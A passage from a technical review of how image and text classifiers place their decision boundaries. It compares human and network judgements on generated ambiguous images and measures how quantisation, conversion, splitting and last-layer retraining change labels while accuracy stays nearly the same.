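Generative models offer a better way to make these images. An autoencoder, for example, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Decoding the average of the codes for a 4 and a 9 ideally gives a single digit whose top is half closed. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and a diffusion model produces an image by removing noise step by step. Researchers can mix the inputs of either model in a similar way.

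### The crossing point and the slope

Suppose a series of images runs from class A at α = 0 to class B at α = 1. The experimenter collects answers at several values of α, plots the share of B answers, and fits an S-shaped curve:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − c))).

The crossing point c is where A and B answers are equally common. The bias is c − 0.5, the crossing point's offset from the midpoint, and it is negative if the observer switches to B before the midpoint. The slope at the crossing point, β/4, measures sensitivity, or how sharply the answers change.

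Two classifiers could both have a slope of 5 but cross at different points, the first 40% of the way along the series and the second 60%. Each gives the wrong answer at most 0.03% of the time at the ends of the series, so both would score almost perfectly on a test set of clear A and B images. Halfway along, the first answers B 88% of the time and the second 12%.

The slope must be interpreted more carefully than the crossing point. A trained network normally gives the same image the same label every time, so on a single series the label jumps from A to B. A gradual curve comes from averaging over several series that switch at different places, or from using the network's probabilities instead of its labels. Probabilities depend on the scale of the logits, so a steeper curve doesn't necessarily mean a different boundary.

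### Equal accuracy and different answers between digits

Vlaar (2021) ran an early direct test in *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*. The study used a GAN to generate images of one MNIST digit turning into another, and collected labels for them from human volunteers and various networks. Networks with the same accuracy on the standard test set behaved differently on these images.

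On generated images that people found hard, however, the predictions of more accurate networks varied less from run to run. High accuracy limits how much runs can disagree on test images, but not on generated ones, so this result is evidence that accuracy and the decision boundary are related. A smaller spread may not be desirable, though. If people are split between 4 and 9 and every run predicts 9, the predictions are consistent but don't show that the image is ambiguous.

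Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected much more human data for *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They steered a diffusion model towards images that one network confidently labelled as one digit and another network as a different digit. They also made images to which a single network gave two digits equal probability. In all, 246 people named the digit in about 20,000 images. The table gives the approximate share of answers that matched each network's label on the images designed to make two networks disagree.

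| Network | MNIST accuracy | People chose its label |
|---|---|---|
| CORnet | 98.9% | nearly 60% |
| Small VGG | 98.2% | nearly 60% |
| Fully connected | 98.3% | 30% |
| Vision transformer | 97.2% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 20% |

The VGG and the fully connected network differ in accuracy by ten test images in 10,000, yet people chose the VGG's label about twice as often. Accuracy is still somewhat related to human agreement, since the most accurate network is at the top of the table and the least accurate is at the bottom.

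Wei and colleagues then trained the networks further on a mixture of MNIST and people's answers. In their main comparison, accuracy on MNIST hardly changed, but the networks became about 20% better at predicting people's answers to in-between images they had not trained on. For the VGG, the rank correlation between the network's uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement about it rose from 0.08 to 0.74. The boundary between digits can therefore change a lot while accuracy stays nearly the same, although here the researchers set out to change the boundary.

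### Ducks, elephants and rabbits

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured crossing points and slopes for people and networks on the same images. Inspired by the duck–rabbit drawing, which people can see as either animal, they made the images with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. CLIP, a network that relates text to images, turned each prompt into a list of numbers, and they mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit", with the rabbit's share at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. They also varied the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the text steers the image, over six values from 2.5 to 15. Ten random starts for each combination gave 300 images.

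Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same images. ImageNet has no single duck or rabbit class, so Hu and colleagues averaged each classifier's probabilities over two duck classes and three rabbit classes, then converted the two averages into a probability of "rabbit". They used these probabilities to draw random answers for 19 simulated participants per classifier, then fitted the same type of curve to the human and simulated answers.

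| Observer | Crossing point, guidance 2.5 | Crossing point, guidance 15 | Slope, guidance 2.5 | Slope, guidance 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.494 | 0.485 | 3.94 | 6.79 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.427 | 0.445 | 4.10 | 9.03 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.416 | 0.430 | 5.65 | 8.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.404 | 0.435 | 5.26 | 8.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.400 | 0.436 | 5.11 | 8.63 |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 0.430 | 4.66 | 8.52 |
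| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.396 | 0.443 | 4.63 | 9.02 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.382 | 0.430 | 4.56 | 8.93 |
| AlexNet | 0.362 | 0.464 | 3.19 | 3.92 |

People switched close to the middle at every guidance scale, while all eight classifiers switched earlier and so favoured "rabbit". On images from the pure prompts, seven classifiers got all 120 right and AlexNet missed one. At guidance 2.5, all eight classified every pure-prompt image correctly, but their switch points ranged from 0.36 to 0.43. The gap between classifiers and people was larger than the gaps among classifiers. At guidance 15, all the classifiers except AlexNet switched within 0.015 of one another, and CORnet-S, whose design imitates the brain's visual system, was no closer to people than the rest.

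The extra rabbit class does not explain the bias toward "rabbit", because the method averages the probabilities within each group. If the two duck classes and the three rabbit classes each hold half of the probability, their averages are 1/4 and 1/6, so the normalized probability of "rabbit" is only 0.4. However, the duck classes cover only drakes and red-breasted mergansers, which might make the network less likely to choose "duck". The method also ignores ImageNet's other 995 classes, so the crossing point may not lie on the network's actual decision boundary.

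Most classifiers also had steeper transitions than people. The exception was AlexNet, the oldest of the eight, whose slope was steeper than the human one at guidance 7.5 but much shallower at 12.5 and 15. The exact values are doubtful because most of the published slopes lie above their 95% intervals. At guidance 15, however, the intervals for the seven steeper classifiers hardly overlap with the interval for people.

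Twenty other people and the same classifiers then judged a series from elephant to rabbit, with less consistent results. AlexNet leaned towards "elephant" at every guidance scale, while the other classifiers mostly leaned slightly towards "rabbit". At guidance 2.5, people switched from one animal to the other at 0.526, which was farther from the middle than the switch point of any classifier except AlexNet. At guidance 15, only three of the eight classifiers had steeper slopes than people. The early switch and the sharp transition therefore depend partly on the pair of animals.

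### Images that split two robust classifiers

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) introduced the idea of making images on which two networks disagree and asking people to choose between the networks' answers. It used MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, extended the method to four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They searched the inputs of a GAN for images that one classifier put in one class, such as lion, and another put in a different class, such as race car. Sixty people chose between the two classes, and each of the 1,008 images received ten judgements.

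Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers give opposite answers on every image and each human answer therefore matches exactly one of them. None of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

A better test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgements and with one another on only 67.2%, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Since the images were designed to be hard for similar networks, the classifiers would probably agree more often on in-between images chosen at random. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with people and accuracy on ordinary images, though a test of 17 classifiers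 could detect only a strong one.

### Categorical perception inside networks

People find it easier to tell apart two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than two equally different stimuli on the same side. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal looked for it in networks by measuring how much the activity of each layer changes between neighbouring images in a series.

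On a series of images running from a 4 to a 9, the change was fairly even before training. After training, it peaked clearly where the network's answer switched. Across many such series, the peak was stronger in deeper layers. In a convolutional network with about 95% accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs, the early layers responded mostly to visible changes, such as a tongue appearing, while the last hidden layer responded most strongly where a cat turned into a dog.

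Their explanation is that noise inside a network does most harm near the boundary, where a small error can change the answer. Efficient training should therefore make a layer most sensitive where the class probabilities change fastest. For two classes, let p be the probability of class B and ℓ its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The relevant rate of change is

F = (ℓ′)² p(1 − p),

where ℓ′ is the slope of the log odds along the series. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary and falls to 0.09 where p is 0.9. If ℓ′ is constant, F peaks exactly at the boundary. If the log odds get steeper on one side, the peak moves that way. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, found that the peak is generally near the boundary but not exactly on it, and that the shift is typically small.

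The peak occurs at the network's own boundary, so classifiers that switch classes at 40% and 60% could both show good categorical perception, with peaks in different places.

### How much depends on the generator

The image generator can affect the result as much as the classifier does. In the duck–rabbit experiment, raising the guidance scale from 2.5 to 15 moved AlexNet's crossing point by 0.10, more than the gap between any two classifiers at a single setting. The middle of the series is also somewhat arbitrary, because an image generated from the midpoint between two CLIP embeddings need not look halfway between the animals. This is a problem when comparing one observer's crossing point with the midpoint of 0.5, but not when comparing observers on the same images.

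Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, choose the classifier's confidence first, then search a generator's codes for plausible images that produce it. When they searched for MNIST images with equal probabilities for 1 and 7, the images they found averaged 49% for each. They found no such image for 0 and 7. These searches used a variational autoencoder, which makes blurry digits. With a GAN, whose digits are sharper, they rarely found ambiguous images. They suggest that GANs may be difficult to search, but a sharper generator may also produce fewer ambiguous digits.

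Generated images can also contain traces that affect networks but not people. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) tested whether people and classifiers could tell which of two diffusion models had produced an image. For some pairs of models, classifiers trained for the task were extremely accurate, while people were close to chance. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the shift they measured comes from the classifiers' training or from the statistics of the generated images.

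### What the right answer is

Unlike a clear photograph of a duck, an image that lies between two classes may have no correct label. The mix of classes used to generate the image is a poor substitute, since people often see something else. It seems more reasonable to ask a network to match the spread of human answers, for example by giving "4" a probability of 60% when 60% of people say the digit is a 4.

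But people differ in systematic ways. When Wei and colleagues adapted a network to each of their 246 participants, the adapted network predicted that person's answers better in 241 cases. A network that matches the average person will therefore be wrong about many individuals.

Other in-between images have a right answer, because they are ambiguous only to networks. The people in the study by Reznik and colleagues were unanimous about some of the images, but even on those, the four targeted classifiers agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. It is fair to count these disagreements as network errors.

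Some pairs of classes may have no plausible image between them. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) reports that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most classes of Fashion-MNIST. The paper's generator often overlaid two items of clothing instead of producing one ambiguous item, and one supposedly ambiguous image was plainly an ankle boot. It makes little practical difference whether a network changes its classification 40% or 60% of the way from a boot to a shirt.

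## Compressed and rebuilt copies that keep their accuracy

Engineers often replace a trained network with a smaller or faster copy before they put it on a phone or in a car. They usually accept the copy if its accuracy is within some tolerance of the original's. Unlike in a comparison of two training runs, the original network is the reference, so any label the copy changes counts as a disagreement, even if the new label is correct.

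### How rounding the weights moves the boundary

Quantisation means storing each of a network's weights in fewer than the usual 32 bits. An 8-bit weight can have only 256 different values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. The simplest method spaces the permitted values evenly and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, the permitted values are about 0.008 apart at 8 bits and 0.14 apart at 4 bits, so a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.402 at 8 bits and 0.429 at 4 bits.

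The rounding errors change the logits slightly, so the points where two logits tie move. Kiseleva estimates how far by the same reasoning as the one-step distance estimate. The shift is about

|change in the logit gap| / length of the gap's gradient.

The same rounding can move the boundary much farther in some places than in others. If it changes the gap by 0.1, the boundary moves by 0.0125 where the gradient has length 8, but by 0.2 where it has length 0.5.

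Whether an image changes label doesn't depend on the gradient, because dividing the shift by the image's estimated distance from the boundary cancels the gradient and leaves the change in the gap as a share of the gap. If rounding changes each logit by at most η, the gap narrows by at most 2η, which happens when the top logit falls by η and another logit rises by η. An image therefore keeps its label if its gap is larger than 2η. With logits of 7, 3 and 1, the gap is 4, so the label stays the same as long as every logit changes by less than 2. Many images with smaller gaps will also keep their labels, because the two logits rarely move in opposite directions by the full amount.

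### A distance between boundary maps

To compare boundaries over a wider area, Kiseleva lays a grid over a slice and marks every cell whose corners do not all have the same label. The marked cells form a boundary mask. If S is the original network's mask and S′ is the copy's, the Jaccard distance between them is

1 − |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|,

where the vertical bars count cells. It is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks with no cell in common. Two masks of 100 cells each that share 60 have a distance of 1 − 60/140 = 0.57.

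Kiseleva first applied this to a network with one hidden layer that reads small images of handwritten digits.

| Bits per weight | Test accuracy | Changed test labels | Changed points on the slice | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.56% | 0 | 0.6% | 0.428 |
| 4 | 97.33% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 0.970 |
| 3 | 96.44% | 2.2% | 32.2% | 0.985 |
| 2 | 87.78% | 11.3% | 59.3% | 0.986 |

The original's accuracy was also 97.56%. These percentages fit a test set of 450 images, so the 4-bit copy changed the label of only one. Labels rarely changed because most images were much farther from the boundary than it moved. The estimated median shift at 4 bits was 0.029, while about nine in ten test images were an estimated 0.18 or more from the original boundary.

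Jaccard distance exaggerates small shifts, so a value of 0.970 does not necessarily mean that the boundary moved far. Suppose the boundary is a vertical line one cell wide on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. If the copy's line is one cell to the right, the masks have no cell in common and the distance is 1, although only about 1% of the slice has changed label. Moving the line by 50 cells also gives a distance of 1. The result also depends on the grid, because a shift that stays within one cell of a coarse grid can cross several cells of a fine one.

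Kiseleva recommends reading the Jaccard distance together with the share of slice points that change label, and the digits results show why. From 4 bits to 2 bits, that share grew from under a tenth to well over half, but the distance hardly changed because it was already close to its maximum. At 8 bits, the distance was 0.428 although only 0.6% of the points changed label, so the boundary mostly moved very slightly. The 4-bit copy is a better example of a hidden difference, since it changed the labels of nearly a tenth of the slice points but only one test label.

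### Changed labels at nearly the same accuracy

Kiseleva's largest experiment used a compact convolutional network on the whole of CIFAR-10, with three seeds. Rounding the weights to 6 bits reduced accuracy by 0.29 percentage points on average but changed the predicted labels of 5.3% of the test images. Most of these images were in the boundary band, defined here as the 20% of images with the smallest logit gaps in the original network. Rounding changed the labels of 24.5% of the images in the band, or about 490 of 2,000, compared with about 40 of the other 8,000.

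The original network was only 70% accurate, so it probably had many images with small gaps, and converting a stronger network might change fewer labels. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested stronger networks by applying standard conversion tools to four ImageNet classifiers and a text classifier, and compared the image classifiers' labels on 7,854 photographs from 20 classes. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every label. Four of the main 8-bit conversions of the image classifiers kept accuracy within one percentage point, but each changed more than 2% of the labels.

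| Network | Conversion tool | Change in accuracy (points) | Labels that differ from the original's | Labels that differ between two 8-bit copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | −0.48 | 2.48% | 1.73% |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% | 1.60% |
| DeiT-tiny (a vision transformer) | LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% | 4.16% |

In the first row, the copy and the original give different labels to about 320 photographs, or one in 25. The copy corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones, and the remaining changes were from one wrong label to another. If each of the 216 corrections and new mistakes were as likely to be one as the other, chance could easily produce a difference of 12, so there is no sign that this copy is less accurate than the original.

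For most of these photographs, the top two labels had similar probabilities. In one typical example, the original ResNet-50 gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, while the LiteRT copy gave the spaniel 0.16 and the retriever 0.12. For ResNet-50, a photograph whose label changed had a smaller gap between its top two probabilities than an unchanged one 90% to 97% of the time. This pattern was much weaker for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, where 8-bit conversion lowered accuracy by between 2.6 and 84 points. The logits of those networks presumably changed so much that even large gaps did not prevent label changes, but an ordinary accuracy test would catch such failures.

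The last column compares two copies from the same tool. The tools use a sample of images to set the range of values inside the network, and Rane repeated each conversion with a different sample of 256 images. If the two copies differed from the original independently, they would disagree with each other more often than with the original. DeiT-tiny's copies do, but ResNet-50's do not, so ResNet-50's copies must share some of their changes from the original, perhaps because their weights are rounded in the same way.

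Quantisation of this kind still changes far fewer labels than retraining from scratch. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that repeated training runs of a similar ResNet produced different labels for 15.2% of ImageNet images, though their test images covered all 1,000 classes.

A quantised copy can disagree with its original more often when the images are unlike the training data. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared originals and quantised copies on 42 altered or unfamiliar sets of images and texts. Artificial alterations such as blur and fog raised the disagreement rate by up to 5.28 percentage points. A copy that passes tests on clean photographs may therefore disagree with the original more often in use.

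### Choosing the number of bits

Kiseleva proposes a rule for choosing how many bits to keep. An engineer quantises the network at several bit widths, tests each copy on calibration images, and takes the smallest width that satisfies a set of limits. These limits cap the loss of accuracy, the share of changed labels, and three measures of change in the boundary: its median shift relative to the median boundary distance, the angle by which it has turned, and the Jaccard distance on chosen slices. If no width meets every limit, the procedure returns the one that comes closest, and the engineer has to relax a limit, try another method or accept the change.

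The table compares the full rule with a simpler one that limits only accuracy loss and changed labels. The CIFAR-10 row comes from a small network and a subset of 10,000 images.

| Images | Simpler rule | Labels changed | Full rule | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 bits | 0.94% | 8 bits | 0.22% |
| MNIST | 3 bits | 3.47% | 4 bits | 1.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 bits | 6.77% | 5 bits | 1.70% |
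| CIFAR-10 | 6 bits | 3.67% | 8 bits | 0.83% |

The full rule preserved more labels in every case, but only by keeping more bits. An engineer could probably get the same result without measuring the boundary, by using the simpler rule with a stricter limit on changed labels. Kiseleva also reports a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 between the relative boundary shift on calibration images and changed labels on new images. Both quantities rise as the number of bits falls, so a high correlation is to be expected.

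It is fairer to compare copies with the same number of bits. Kiseleva rounded each weight so as to preserve the original's logits on calibration images, then added a penalty for changing the gaps of images near the boundary. On the CIFAR-10 subset at 4 bits, the penalty reduced the Jaccard distance from 0.457 to 0.435 but changed more labels overall. At 6 bits it preserved no more labels, and at 3 bits it increased the Jaccard distance. Measuring the boundary helps to check a copy, but there is little evidence so far that it helps to make a better one.

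Rane's check takes less work. Before converting a model, the engineer picks the 200 images with the smallest probability gaps from a pool of 2,000 training images, and later rejects a copy if it changes even one of their labels. This flagged all 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5% of labels on the full test set, and none of those that changed no labels. The advantage for detection is modest, since a random set of 200 images caught 95% of the 40. But the low-gap images reveal many more label changes. For example, one ResNet-50 copy changed the labels of 51 low-gap images and only 10 random ones.

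Changed labels can be hard to remove even after they have been found. Hu, Xie and colleagues trained the original network further on inputs where it and its quantised copy disagreed, then quantised it again. The total number of disagreements did not fall, because new ones appeared on other inputs.

### Splitting a classifier into components

Some engineers want to rebuild a network as several smaller ones, which would be easier to test and reuse separately. Lee and colleagues ask when this is possible without changing the network's decisions. They make one component per class. The component for "cat" returns the cat logit and the highest logit among the other classes. The combined classifier compares each component's logit for its own class and picks the class with the highest. At this stage every component is a full copy of the original network, so the combined classifier gives the same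 labels.

The next step removes parts of each component. Training leaves the weights unchanged and learns which whole neurons or channels to switch off, aiming to switch off half of them. It uses ordinary inputs and inputs close to the original model's decision boundary. To find inputs near the boundary, Lee and colleagues follow the gradient until the label changes. This may overshoot the boundary, so they then use bisection to get close to it.

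The result has to pass three tests. The combined classifier may disagree with the original on at most 10% of the inputs in the boundary band (the 20% with the smallest logit gaps). Each component must have lost at least 30% of its units. For any two components, the shared units may make up at most half of all the units used by either, which prevents the method from returning the same network several times.

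| Network | Task | Disagreement in the band | Largest overlap | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | DBPedia-14 (text, 14 classes) | 5.21% | 0.36 | yes |
| BERT-small | AG News (text, 4 classes) | 21.25% | 0.40 | no |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | above the limit, no figure given | within the limit | no |
| DeiT-small | CIFAR-10 | above the limit, no figure given | within the limit | no |

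Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be split in this way but vision models are hard to split, because vision models spread the information about each class over shared features. The evidence for this difference is weak, since splitting also failed on one of the two language tasks and succeeded on only one dataset. The paper gives no accuracies for the rebuilt vision networks, so these experiments don't show whether a rebuilt image classifier can keep its accuracy while its boundary changes.

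The procedure did preserve the vision networks' labels near the boundary when it could remove individual weights instead of whole units, but the resulting components overlapped almost completely. An existing pruning method gave a similar result on DBPedia-14, where it disagreed with the original on only 0.97% of the band but produced components with an overlap of 0.99. It therefore seems possible to remove weights from these networks without much change near the boundary, but harder to divide them into separate parts.

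A copy could agree with the original throughout the band around the boundaries and still label a patch deep inside the cat region "dog". Lee and colleagues' theorem therefore adds a term for disagreements outside the band, which must be measured separately. That term would have been small in Kiseleva's CIFAR-10 experiment, since only about 40 of the 530 changed labels were outside the band.

### Retraining only the final layer

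An experiment in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* made a smaller change, retraining only a network's last layer from different starting weights. The encoders (the frozen earlier layers) included a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. To look for a label change, the researchers moved the encoder's summary of an image step by step to raise the score of the runner-up class, within a fixed distance and number of steps. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest results among the retrained last layers, in percentage points.

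| Images | Encoder | Range of accuracy | Range of successful label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50 | 0 | 13 |
| MNIST | ResNet-50 | 1 | 12 |
| MNIST | ViT-B/16 | 1 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 2 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT-B/16 | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 14 | 36 |

In most rows, accuracy was almost constant while the success of the search varied considerably. Some of this variation may come from the length of the search's steps. Each step is proportional to the runner-up class's weights, so doubling every weight and bias in the final layer doubles the step length without moving the boundary. The search can therefore reach the boundary in fewer steps when the final layer has larger weights.

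A second experiment avoids much of this problem by measuring distance to the boundary with the one-step estimate, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. Increasing the penalty on large weights shifted the average distance on every dataset, while accuracy stayed nearly the same. So the last layer alone can move the boundary, at least in the space of summaries.

The large effect of the starting weights is also surprising, because a linear layer trained with a penalty on large weights has only one best solution, and long enough training should reach it from any start. The researchers stopped training early, based on validation accuracy, which may have left the final layers at different distances from that solution. Longer training might remove part of the effect.

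### When a copy should match its original

A copy's agreement with the original matters most when another system relies on the original's exact decisions. Some cars, for example, have redundant computers that are supposed to reach the same answer. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several processors. Processors that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 test images, while those with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. Accuracy was about the same, and the 32-bit version gave identical labels on every pair of processors tested. Two computers that disagree on about 4% of images are a problem for a system that treats disagreement as a fault, however accurate each computer is.

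In other uses, the kind of change matters more than the number of changes. In *Compress and Compare* (2024), practitioners examined the mistakes of compressed image classifiers and considered many acceptable, such as confusing a Great Dane with another breed of dog. But one participant found that a network's accuracy on stoves had dropped by 22%, while its overall accuracy had dropped by only a few percent. The compressed network had linked stoves with microwaves. Breaking accuracy down by class would reveal the drop without measuring the boundary.

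Many networks are needed to tell whether compression changes an image's label systematically or by chance. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) trains many networks with and without pruning (the removal of weights) and compares each image's most common label in the two groups. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) extends the comparison to quantised networks, with 30 networks at each level of compression. Accuracy was much lower on the images whose most common label changed than on the test set as a whole. These images were evidently hard to classify, so the original network's label is an unreliable standard for many of them.

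The main argument against demanding a perfect match is that a copy can differ from the original by correcting its mistakes. In Kiseleva's experiments on the CIFAR-10 subset, some networks trained further with simulated 4-bit rounding met the accuracy limit but labelled 16.7% of test images differently from the original. If the network is new and nobody depends on its old answers, that difference alone is little reason to reject the copy. It is more useful to compare the mistakes the copy corrects with those it introduces, preferably class by class.

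Some changes to a network are meant to move its decision boundary. Adversarial training does this to make the network more robust. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, cited in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, found that retraining the last layer is enough to make a network robust to spurious correlations, such as the one between cows and grass. If the retrained network recognises a cow on a beach that the original network missed, a test of agreement with the original would count the correct answer as an error.
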